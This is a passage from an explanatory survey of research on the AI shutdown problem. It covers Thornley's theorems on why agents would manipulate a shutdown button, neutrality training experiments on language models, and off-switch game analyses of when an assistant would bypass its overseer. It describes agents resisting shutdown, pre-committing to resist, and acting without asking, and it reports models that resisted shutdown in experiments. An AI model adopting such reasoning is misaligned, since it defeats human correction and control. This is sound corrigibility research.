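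| **Indifference to manipulation.** The agent does not care in itself whether it has tried to influence the button. | First | Removes any aversion to interfering |
| **Indifference to shifts.** Moving probability between equally good lotteries makes no difference. | First | Running on after interfering is as good as running on after leaving the button alone |
| **Better chances.** The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X rather than Y. | First | Turns a preference for running on into a choice to interfere |
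| **Completeness** | Second and Third | Rules out preferential gaps between long and short runs |
| **Pareto indifference.** Two runs are equally good if they have the same utility at each step and the same time of shutdown. | Third | A list of utilities can stand for a whole run |
| **Patience.** The agent sometimes accepts less now for more later. | Third | Determines how much the agent will sacrifice |

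None of the theorems assumes continuity or the full independence axiom. Indifference to manipulation, Pareto indifference and patience are premises about what the agent wants.

The First Theorem shows which option the agent will choose, but not how much it would give up for that option. An expected-utility maximiser in the example gains 2.4 units of utility by interfering, so it will interfere if it has to give up less than 2.4 units to do so. The better-chances condition implies only that the agent will interfere when it gives up nothing by doing so. An agent that puts today's work first and uses tomorrow's work only to break ties can satisfy all six conditions, yet it will not give up a minute of today's work to keep running tomorrow.

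Completeness is not among the six conditions, but the theorem applies only if the agent prefers running on to shutdown or the reverse. If the agent has a preferential gap between them, nothing follows. The Second Theorem assumes completeness, which excludes all such gaps, and limits how often a useful agent can be indifferent between a long run and a short one:

1. Suppose the agent has no preference between a long run L and a short run S.
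2. By completeness, it must be indifferent between them.
3. Let L+ be a slightly better long run, so the agent prefers L+ to L.
4. By transitivity, it prefers L+ to S.

Thornley applies the First Theorem to an agent that discovers facts. To be useful, the agent should prefer finding more facts to fewer, at least when shutdown comes at the same time in both cases. If it can find zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. An agent with complete preferences can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs, so it has a preference in at least 30. The First Theorem implies that it then has a reason to influence the button.

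The Third Theorem shows how much an agent will give up to prevent shutdown. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and is indifferent between shutting down after the first step and running for a second step in which it finds nothing. By transitivity, it prefers finding no facts at the first step and 101 at the second to finding 50 and then shutting down. It will therefore give up 50 facts to prevent shutdown, and a more patient agent would give up more.

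The general proof uses completeness to limit an agent's preferences between continuing and shutting down to three possibilities. An agent that prefers continuing will sometimes give something up to prevent shutdown, and one that prefers shutdown will sometimes give something up to cause it. An indifferent agent will do either if the terms are good enough. Without completeness, the agent could instead have a preferential gap, and the proof cannot show that such an agent would give anything up to prevent or cause shutdown.

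To be sure an agent won't manipulate the button, designers must make the agent violate at least one of the conditions. Thornley considers whether a useful agent could violate each one, and whether this would help. An agent that violates backward induction doesn't look even one step ahead, and an impatient agent is less useful. Armstrong's method violates option set independence, but has the problems described above. Designers could also train the agent to be averse to manipulating the button, but Thornley doubts that they could tell whether the aversion was general and strong enough. An agent that had learned not to block the button might still build a decoy, or discover an opportunity so good that it outweighed the aversion.

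### What a shutdown request changes

Thorstad does not dispute the First Theorem but argues that it leaves out the most important event, a person asking the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog prefers eating something disgusting to dropping it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent's preference before a request may be a poor guide to what it will do afterwards.

One reason is that a request is evidence. Suppose the agent in the earlier example hears an urgent request to stop and concludes that running on has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster, with a utility of −20. The expected utility of running on is now 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, less than the 4 for shutdown. Interfering would lower the agent's expected utility from 2.5 to 1.3. The off-switch game relies on the same kind of reasoning.

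This is consistent with the First Theorem, which now implies that the agent will try to cause the shutdown button to be pressed. Thornley counts that as a failure. Thorstad drops the requirement that the agent not try to cause this, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may be right to encourage people to stop it.

The request also changes the histories that the agent compares. An agent that cares about people's wishes may be indifferent about touching the button when nobody has said anything, but not about defying a direct request. In that case, it violates indifference to manipulation.

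Thornley argues that the shutdown problem is worth studying because developers may fail to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that such an agent can still care enough about people not to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Thornley's theorem does not show that agents will lack this much concern.

But the effect of a request depends on what the agent wants. An agent that cares only about paperclips learns from it mainly that people are likely to press the button. If the request raises the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.9, leaving the button alone is worth only 4.6 and interfering is still worth 9.4, so the benefit of interfering doubles from 2.4 to 4.8. Thorstad's objection therefore weakens the theorem as a prediction about AI in general, but designers still need protection against an agent with the wrong goals.

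### Giving up completeness

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown, and its length is the time until shutdown. Such an agent could prefer making five paperclips to making four if shutdown came at the same time in both cases, but it would have no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

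*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also recommends incomplete preferences, using a model in which a machine assists a person who can instruct it to shut down. Preferential gaps need not expose an agent to sure losses, as Thornley and Petersen argued in reply to the coherence argument.

An agent that follows Thornley's proposal chooses at random between running for different lengths of time, but it need not choose at random whether to resist shutdown. A competent agent is never certain how long it will run. It might think that allowing shutdown gives a 99 per cent chance of stopping now and a 1 per cent chance of stopping later, and that resisting reverses these figures. Both options then give some chance to each length, so the agent can have a preference between them.

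The derivation runs as follows:

1. The agent has preferences only between lotteries that give some chance to exactly the same lengths. Thornley derives this from the trained preferences and three further conditions.
2. If the agent has no preference among several outcomes, it prefers not to pay to change their probabilities. Someone who likes every flavour on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel equally won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.
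3. Therefore the agent won't pay to make one length more likely than another. Thornley calls this neutrality.
4. Resisting shutdown nearly always costs time, energy or computing power that the agent could use for its goals.
5. Therefore the agent will almost never resist.

Step 5 also assumes that the agent never chooses an option when it prefers another available one. The table shows Thornley's example of an agent that makes paperclips.

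| Option | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Average paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average resists. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because resisting leaves it with one paperclip fewer whenever shutdown comes.

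Step 4 has exceptions. An agent might build a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Thornley suggests providing several ways to shut the agent down, so it is unlikely to block them all by accident. In another case, surviving an attempt to resist would be evidence that the agent is powerful and can make many more paperclips. Resisting could then look better if shutdown comes late and worse if it comes early, and neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting.

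### What neutral agents do instead

Neutrality alone doesn't determine how an agent invests. Suppose it can earn a user $1 now, or $3 at the next step if it is still running. The first option is better if shutdown comes early and the second if it comes late. Thornley therefore assumes that the agent satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms when comparing lotteries of a single length. With transitivity and a weak form of independence, it follows that the agent chooses X over Y whenever

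Σ u_l(X) > Σ u_l(Y),

where u_l(X) is the expected utility of X if shutdown comes at time l, and the sums run over all the possible times. An expected-utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of shutdown at that time, given the option it chooses. The neutral agent leaves those probabilities out, as if it could not affect them. In the example, taking $1 now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests.

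In training, the agent chooses between trajectories of different lengths and has preferential gaps, so it violates completeness. In deployment, every option gives some probability to the same trajectory lengths. Thornley's result implies that the agent's preferences over those options are complete, but they violate independence.

In an example adapted from Soares and colleagues, an agent will earn $2 and then see the result of a coin toss. After heads, it will run for one more step and earn nothing. After tails, it would earn $3 more in that step, but there is an 80 per cent chance that people will shut it down first. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown after tails and cut this chance to 20 per cent.

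If shutdown comes early, the agent has earned $2 with or without the robot. If shutdown comes late, its average earnings are $2.50 without the robot and $3.33 with it, because more of the longer runs are profitable with the robot. The agent therefore builds the robot. But if it waited until the coin had landed tails, it would refuse to pay anything to resist shutdown.

Thornley expects such cases to cause little trouble, because the agent must be able to commit itself in advance and doing so uses resources. But under Thornley's rule, an agent that values a dollar equally in long and short runs would pay up to about 42 cents for the robot. The resources used to commit prevent this behaviour only if they are large compared with what the agent stands to gain.

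### Training for neutrality

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first trained simple agents to choose at random between trajectory lengths. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks.

The agents move around a grid and collect coins of different values. Each game ends after a fixed number of steps unless the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. In one grid, the agent has two steps, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it presses the button, it gets a third step and can reach a coin worth 4.

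The agent plays each grid 32 times in a row. Apart from a factor that is the same for every length, the reward for a coin worth c is

λⁿ × c/m,

where m is the most the agent could collect in a game of the length it has chosen, n is the number of earlier games in the series in which it chose that length, and λ is 0.9. Dividing by m means that a perfect long game earns no more than a perfect short one. If the agent has already played three long games and one short one, a perfect long game earns 0.9² = 0.81 times as much as a perfect short one. The games look identical to the agent, so it can't simply alternate. It does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting as much as it can.

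Cullen and colleagues trained agents with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on new grids. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses each of two lengths half the time. A 79–21 split scores about 0.74. Usefulness is the average share of the coins available at the chosen length that the agent collects.

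| Training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The agents with the new reward were less useful on the training grids but more useful on the test grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept them from overfitting.

After training on multiple-choice versions of the task, Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, chose the best short option on 564 of 1,000 new prompts and the best long option on the other 436. When trained with an ordinary reward instead, it always chose the best long option.

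These tests measure whether the agent chooses randomly between run lengths, but the safety argument depends on the agent refusing to give anything up for a longer run. On 100 prompts that offered a chance to influence a human overseer, the new training reduced how often the model did so from 91 to 47 per cent. This is weak evidence for neutrality, because a model that had only learned to choose at random between two options would score about 50 per cent.

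A later write-up of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a better test on the larger models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one prompt, a model drafting a mayor's speech has a 60 per cent chance of being shut down early and scoring 4, and a 40 per cent chance of being shut down late and scoring 9. It can interfere to reduce the chance of early shutdown to 30 per cent, but this lowers both scores by a point. A neutral agent should refuse, even though interfering raises the average score from 6 to 6.5.

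Before training, the average probability of interfering was 0.62 for Qwen and 0.42 for Llama. Training cut Qwen's figure to 0.30 and Llama's to 0.23. Both results are well below one half, so the models had learned more than random choice, but a fully neutral model would never interfere on these prompts. In control tests, Llama was also reluctant to interfere when interfering would have improved its score at every length, which suggests that it had partly learned a cruder rule against changing the time of shutdown. Qwen's choices in these tests were closer to the theory.

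### The cost of ignoring length

Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off if they haven't paid their taxes, whether or not they go to jail. This argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent likewise ignores that pressing the button would give it more time to collect coins.

Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a car owner refuses to pay $10 to a shady character who offers to protect the car. The owner would rather keep the money whether or not someone smashes the windscreen. Refusing is a mistake because the owner would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than keep the money and have a smashed one. The neutral agent has no corresponding preference for a longer run, so it loses nothing by its own preferences.

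That answers the charge of bad reasoning, but Thorstad's main complaint is about performance. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100. An ordinary agent collects 100, while one that chooses each length half the time averages 50.5. Both agents can score perfectly on usefulness, because the measure counts only the coins available in the length chosen. The loss has no upper limit, since the long game could offer any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

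Thornley replies that deployed agents won't choose lengths at random, because they will choose between lotteries that give some chance to every length. They can still make long-term investments and avoid accidents. A robot that collects rubbish, for example, will wait for traffic to pass, since getting hit by a car doesn't count as shutdown.

This removes the coin toss, but the agent still forgoes the gain. A neutral agent that has to give something up for a longer run will always refuse, however much more it could achieve. In the example of the mayor's speech, the answer that counts as success in the experiment lowers the expected score by half a point. People could avoid some of this loss by extending the run themselves.

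Neutral agents can also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2. If it steals, it has a 99 per cent chance of being shut down before it can earn a further $100. If it works, the chance is 1 per cent. Working earns the user an average of $100 and stealing only $3, but the neutral agent steals, because stealing leaves it with a dollar more no matter when shutdown comes. Thornley replies that people can shut this agent down and retrain it to dislike theft. That is a good reply when the first mistake is small, but it doesn't help if the act causes irreversible harm before anyone can respond.

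Thorstad concludes that developers should find out how likely agents are to resist shutdown before accepting such a loss of performance. If ordinary training already produces agents that honour urgent requests, neutrality sacrifices a lot of performance for little benefit. If ordinary training sometimes produces agents that ignore these requests, the loss may be worth accepting so that those agents can be corrected.

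### Whether trained agents can keep the gaps

Researchers first need to distinguish a gap in the agent's preferences from indifference, by checking whether a slight improvement to the long run makes the agent reliably choose it. The results for Llama-3.2-3B suggest a gap, because the model chose each length about half the time even though the long option was always worth more, by varying amounts. However, this was a small model choosing from a list, not an agent carrying out a long task.

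A harder test would be to train a neutral agent further on ordinary tasks that reward longer runs. Developers want systems that finish long projects, and such training could teach an agent to prefer longer runs. If the agent still chose randomly between lengths afterward, the gaps would be more than a temporary effect of the special reward. Researchers could also reverse the order to see whether neutrality training can remove a preference the agent has already learned.

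Varying how much an agent gains by interfering would show whether it is neutral about how long it runs or has a weak preference for running longer. In the speech example, interfering raises the average score by only half a point. Researchers could increase this gain while ensuring that interference still lowers the score at every length. A neutral agent would still refuse to interfere, but an agent with a weak preference would start once the gain was large enough.

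Cullen and colleagues plan to test agents in more complex environments, including ones where language models operate computers. *ShutdownMod* (2026) shows how to turn any agent trajectory into a shutdown evaluation, which could extend such tests to many kinds of work.

Thornley expects neutrality to generalise better than human values, because it is simple and trainers can easily observe when a run ends. Cullen and colleagues intend to compare neutrality with alternatives. If agents trained to honour shutdown requests did as well as neutral agents in unfamiliar situations, including ones where their other goals were badly wrong, developers would have little reason to give up completeness.

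## Whether an AI that is uncertain about human wishes will defer to people

Thornley's neutral agents allow shutdown because they won't give anything up to change how long they run. Another approach is to give an AI a positive reason to keep its off switch. Its designers would have it try to satisfy a person's preferences but leave it unsure what those preferences are. If the person then reached for the switch, the AI would take this as evidence that it was about to do something they didn't want. Here strong assumptions about rationality support the reassuring conclusion that the AI will defer, so that conclusion may not hold if the assumptions are relaxed.

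### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this idea into a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
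- It can defer, by proposing the action and waiting. The person then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

The robot's only aim is to maximise the person's utility. A rational person allows the action exactly when U, its utility to them, is at least 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse in expectation than acting without asking or switching off. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

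*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the theorem with an example from Stuart Russell. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking it at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, Alice has a 60 per cent chance of approving, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she rejects it and gets 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 points come from the 40 per cent of cases in which Alice prevents an average loss of 20.

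The assistant benefits from waiting only because Alice's answer depends on what she wants. If lightning cancelled 40 per cent of bookings at random, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the assistant would do better to book at once. Uncertainty isn't enough by itself either, because in an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent that can't learn anything about its reward behaves as if the reward were its average.

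### What the theorem assumes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, which implies that free information never hurts an expected-utility maximiser on average. Suppose an agent can learn which of several propositions E is true before it chooses an option f. Good proved that

Σ p(E) × max EU(f given E) ≥ max EU(f),

where each maximum is over the available options. The left side is the value of learning before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The inequality holds because the agent can always ignore what it learns and choose as it would have done anyway. Good assumed that the agent maximises expected utility, is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, and can learn without side effects. Asking Alice about the hotel could have a side effect if the question changed what she wanted.

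The off-switch theorem requires less than this of the robot. A proof in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* uses the fact that deferring to a rational person always yields the better of the two outcomes. Acting at once does worse whenever U is negative, and switching off does worse whenever U is positive. The robot therefore doesn't need to calculate averages. It only has to favour an option that is sometimes better than the others and never worse, which even an agent that violates independence or completeness can do. The theorem demands more of the person, who must always know whether the action is good for them and always answer correctly.

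### Assistants that would rather not ask

Neth's first group of objections concerns agents that do not always want free information. These objections apply when the assistant hears Alice's answer and then decides for itself what to do.

One such agent follows Buchak's theory. An expected-utility maximiser starts from the worst possible outcome and multiplies each possible improvement by its probability. An agent that maximises risk-weighted utility applies a risk function r to the probability first. If the utilities from worst to best are u₁, u₂ and so on, the option is worth

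u₁ + Σ r(p_i) × (u_i − u_{i−1}),

where p_i is the probability of getting at least u_i and the sum starts at i = 2. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a fair coin toss between 0 and 10 is worth 2.5 instead of 5, because the agent gives extra weight to the bad outcome.

This agent may avoid information because the information could mislead it. Suppose a good hotel is worth 8 to Alice and a bad one −10. The assistant is 90 per cent sure that the hotel is good, and Alice's answers are right 80 per cent of the time. An expected-utility maximiser would book even after hearing "no", so asking would do no harm. An assistant with r(p) = p² scores booking without asking at 4.58. After a "no", it would score booking at −1.37 and give up the hotel. Because it expects to lose many good bookings this way, it scores asking at only 3.75 and books without asking.

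Other agents have imprecise probabilities, meaning a set of probability functions instead of a single one, because they lack the evidence to choose exact figures. One cautious rule scores each option by its lowest expected utility under any function in the set. Suppose 60 per cent of guests like the hotel, and Alice gains 10 if she likes it and loses 10 if she doesn't. Booking now therefore has an expected utility of 2.

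The assistant can't tell when Alice is joking, so it thinks her answer could be right anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent of the time. The probability that she would like the hotel could be as low as 39 per cent after a "yes" and 14 per cent after a "no". Either way, the assistant would not book and would get 0, so it prefers to book without asking.

Designers could avoid both problems by building only expected-utility maximisers with precise probabilities. Neth replies that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity, and may want AI systems that act on their behalf to share this trait.

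Even an expected-utility maximiser may refuse information if it doubts its own future reasoning. Exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case, and approximating it is NP-hard too. A machine can also malfunction. Neth expects advanced AI systems to realise that they might update incorrectly, and argues that any such doubt, however small, makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation.

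This objection gives designers a reason to build an off switch that doesn't depend on the robot's reasoning. If a "no" from Alice cancels the booking automatically, the assistant can't draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### Misheard answers

An automatic switch doesn't help if Alice's answer fails to reflect her preferences. The line might be bad, or Alice might be lying or deceiving herself. Suppose the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40. Deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answers are always right. If each answer has a probability ε of being wrong, deferring is worth

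0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

When ε is above about 1.2 per cent, this is less than 40, so the assistant books without asking. The table shows how the limit changes with the assistant's confidence.

| Possible value of the hotel | Chance that Alice wants it | Booking at once | Deferring, if answers are always right | Error rate above which the assistant won't defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
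| −40 to 60 | 60% | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 90% | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 99% | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

Good's theorem still holds in these cases, because learning Alice's answer is different from obeying it. In the middle row, with an error rate of 2 per cent, deferring is worth 39.68. Hearing the answer and then deciding is worth 40, because the assistant expects the booking to be worth about 2.8 even after a "no", and so books the hotel whatever Alice says.

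Risk aversion makes the assistant more willing to defer here, provided that Alice's answer takes effect automatically. With r(p) = p², it would defer rather than book at once for error rates up to about 2 per cent, because deferring protects it from most of the bad outcomes. The effect of risk aversion therefore depends on who makes the final decision.

An AI is sometimes right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But an AI with badly mistaken beliefs about what people want will also refuse to defer to competent adults. Designers made the AI uncertain about people's preferences because they couldn't specify those preferences correctly. Neth argues that they now face the equally hard task of specifying the AI's initial beliefs about those preferences.

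In another of Russell's examples, where much more is at stake than a hotel bill, an AI has a plan to stop climate change that will permanently turn the sky orange. If it is confident enough that people would accept this, and thinks they might give a misleading answer if asked, it will carry out the plan without asking. Neth concedes that an AI might defer in most cases, but replies that a single failure could be irreversible and that people often misreport their preferences.

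### Mistaken and poorly informed overseers

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered people who make mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. They assumed that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The benefit of deferring is then

σ² × s − |μ| × c,

where s is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with U, and c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is more attractive when the robot is less certain and the person's choices track U more closely. A robot with no uncertainty will defer only if the person never makes a mistake.

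Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty made it more willing to defer but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grew with the number of actions available.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows any distribution of U and any pattern of human error. The robot's choice depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the chance that the person decides correctly in each case. Deferring is better than acting at once when the losses people would prevent are larger, on average, than the gains they would mistakenly block.

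The kind of mistake an overseer makes therefore matters as much as the number of mistakes. Suppose the hotel's value is again between −10 and 90. An overseer who misses half of the bad bookings but never blocks a good one prevents an average loss of 0.25, so the assistant defers. A stricter overseer who stops every bad booking but also blocks 2 per cent of good ones prevents an average loss of 0.5 but forgoes an average gain of 0.81, so the assistant bypasses them. This is awkward for safety because the people who are best at catching dangerous actions may also raise more false alarms.

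*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a robot with a mistaken model of people can sometimes do better by obeying them than by acting on what it infers about their wishes. However, the robot needs some way to notice that its model is wrong.

An AI may not fully defer even to a perfectly rational overseer if it knows things that the overseer doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has obtained code to delete files from a person's computer. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code in each case, and not running it is worth 0.

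| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from the question. Their best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, for an average result of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer from the question that the code is modern, so they approve it only on version 2.0, and the average result rises to 7/4.

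Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the person knows everything the AI knows. If the AI could tell the person which code it had, always deferring would be worth 2 on average, and the AI would gain nothing by acting alone. But giving the person only some of the missing information can make the AI defer less. In another version of the example, the person at first sees only whether the operating system is version 1 or version 2, and the assistant always asks. When the person can also distinguish version 1.0 from 1.1, the assistant's best policy is to run one type of code without asking. Giving the AI a slightly larger set of messages can also make it defer less.

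The assistant in these examples has no hidden goal, and bypassing the person does serve them better. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that a perfectly aligned assistant might even keep information from a person for that person's benefit. Overseers can't easily distinguish this from misaligned behaviour, which is a reason to want deference even when deferring serves the person less well.

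### Three proposed requirements

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a robot that must learn what a person wants from examples of their choices. These choices contain random errors, mainly between options of similar value. The robot then decides whether to replace the person's current option with a new one, keep the current one, or defer to the person. The following results assume that asking the person carries no penalty.

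| | Robot certain of the person's utilities | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Person never errs** | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| **Person sometimes errs** | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the figures |

For example, if a robot is sure that the new option is worth 10 more than the old one, it expects to gain 10 by acting. It expects to gain only 9 by deferring to someone who answers correctly 90 per cent of the time.

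Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations to test whether a robot would defer to a person, each with 30 noisy examples of the person's choices. Robots that represented their uncertainty about the person's utilities sometimes deferred, while those that used only a single best estimate never did. Three ways of approximating Bayesian updating led to similar decisions, which suggests that deference does not require the exact calculation, at least in small problems.

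Benavoli and colleagues also show that a robot that is certain what a person wants won't defer if there is any penalty for asking, even if the person never errs. An uncertain robot may not defer either. If the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, deferring gains only half a point, so the assistant won't interrupt Alice if doing so would lose her a full point.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, the same three researchers argue that safe AI must represent uncertainty, allow incomplete preferences and use lexicographic utilities, which are the ranked goals an agent can have if it violates continuity.

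The argument for incomplete preferences concerns the data used to train AI systems. Suppose Alice cares about both comfort and price and can't rank two hotels. If she has to choose one on a form, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat the inconsistency as a mistake and become less likely to defer to her. If she can say that she can't rank the hotels, the robot can learn a separate utility function for each of her concerns.

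This restores the earlier result, but in a weaker form. The paper proves that when the person is rational, no other option is better than deferring according to every one of the person's utility functions, but not that deferring is better than acting. Suppose the robot knows that a different hotel would raise Alice's comfort score by 3 and lower her price score by 2, and that she would keep her present booking if asked. Deferring would leave both scores unchanged, while switching hotels would improve one and worsen the other. The robot therefore has a preferential gap between deferring and switching, so it needs a further rule to defer whenever it has such a gap.

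Lexicographic utilities are meant to make the robot obey shutdown instructions by ranking obedience above its tasks. A large enough job would outweigh a fixed bonus for obeying. If the bonus is 100 and each task is worth 10, the robot will ignore an instruction that would prevent it from finishing 11 tasks. An infinite bonus would make every obedient plan infinitely good, so the robot couldn't choose between them. A lexicographic utility avoids both problems.

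In the model, the person has already decided whether to give the instruction, so it doesn't cover a robot that could stop them from giving it, which is closer to the situation in Thornley's theorems. Training a system to follow such a ranking may also be difficult. The paper cites Schlatter and colleagues' shutdown experiment, in which most language models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which should have priority, than when it was in the user's message.

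The paper relaxes several axioms, but it keeps much of expected utility theory.

| Premise | Treatment in the paper |
|---|---|
| The robot maximises expected utility | Kept in the main model of deference |
| The robot has precise probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule | Kept, though approximations are allowed |
| Completeness | Dropped for people's preferences, and for the robot when it compares options by several utility functions |
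| Independence | Not assumed for people's preferences |
| Continuity | Dropped so that shutdown instructions can have absolute priority |

The paper's replies to Neth depend on the premises it keeps. It argues that a robot can use precise probabilities to learn about imprecise preferences, and that approximate updating is better than ignoring uncertainty. It includes human error from the start and argues that people have little reason to lie to a robot that serves their interests. But it accepts that how to handle an AI that might not update by Bayes' rule remains an open problem. It also finds that whether an uncertain robot defers to fallible people depends on the numbers, which is close to Neth's conclusion.

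Only robots that defer because they want to learn what people prefer need to be uncertain about those preferences. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that a design by Nayebi meets formal criteria for corrigibility using lexicographic utilities, without uncertainty about preferences. Nayebi's paper, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), proves its first result in a modified version of the game that Garber and colleagues introduced. Clark points out that Thornley's neutral agents don't need this uncertainty either.

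### What would settle how robust deference is

Neth concludes that proving an AI will always defer requires strong assumptions, which narrow the range of cases the proof covers. A theorem that bounds the expected harm from an AI acting without asking might be more useful than a guarantee of deference in every case. Researchers would calculate the bound from measured limits on people's error rates and on how wrong the AI's beliefs about their preferences could be.

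Such a theorem would need separate rates for overseers approving harmful actions and blocking good ones. It would also have to cover repeated interactions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what a robot learns from a person's action depends on the person's whole policy, so a mistaken model of that policy could distort many later decisions. With several AI systems, each system's beliefs about people also matter. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) shows that designers can induce deference in particular cases by choosing these beliefs.

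Researchers could test whether an AI treats a veto as evidence by giving it the same task with two kinds of interruption, one from a person who knows whether the task is harmful and one from a random timer. If the AI defers for the reason described in the off-switch game, it should accept the person's veto more readily than the timer's. If it resists both equally, its uncertainty about human wishes is not making it defer.

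A harder test would give the AI a confident but false belief about what its overseer wants, then count how many vetoes it takes to correct it. Researchers could also give the AI another source of information, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem treats the person at the switch as the only one. An assistant that could read Alice's old hotel reviews might disable the switch, read them and then decide for itself whether to book.

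## How closely present AI systems fit the axioms

Whether real AI systems meet the premises of these theorems is an empirical question. Most of the evidence comes from language models, because researchers can ask them thousands of questions and repeat each one in a fresh conversation.

### Preferences among outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 language models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers presented each pair in both orders. They then fitted a bell curve of possible utilities to each outcome, with mean μ and variance σ². The predicted chance that a model picks x over y is

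Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are 1 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x 73 per cent of the time.

These utilities fitted larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. A model that chose at random between the outcomes in each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of triples.

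The researchers also offered models lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its outcomes. The difference was smaller in larger models, even when a model had to work out the probabilities itself, as with a future election. In 20 other scenarios, the value that larger models placed on a starting situation more closely matched its likelihood of leading to a good result. This comes close to the judgement behind the means–ends principle, although saying which situation sounds better is different from taking a means to an end.

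The evidence for completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measured how confidently a model picked the same option across different presentations of a pair, and found that larger models were more decisive. But a model has no way to express a preferential gap when it is forced to choose. If it picks each option half the time, it could be indifferent or have a gap.

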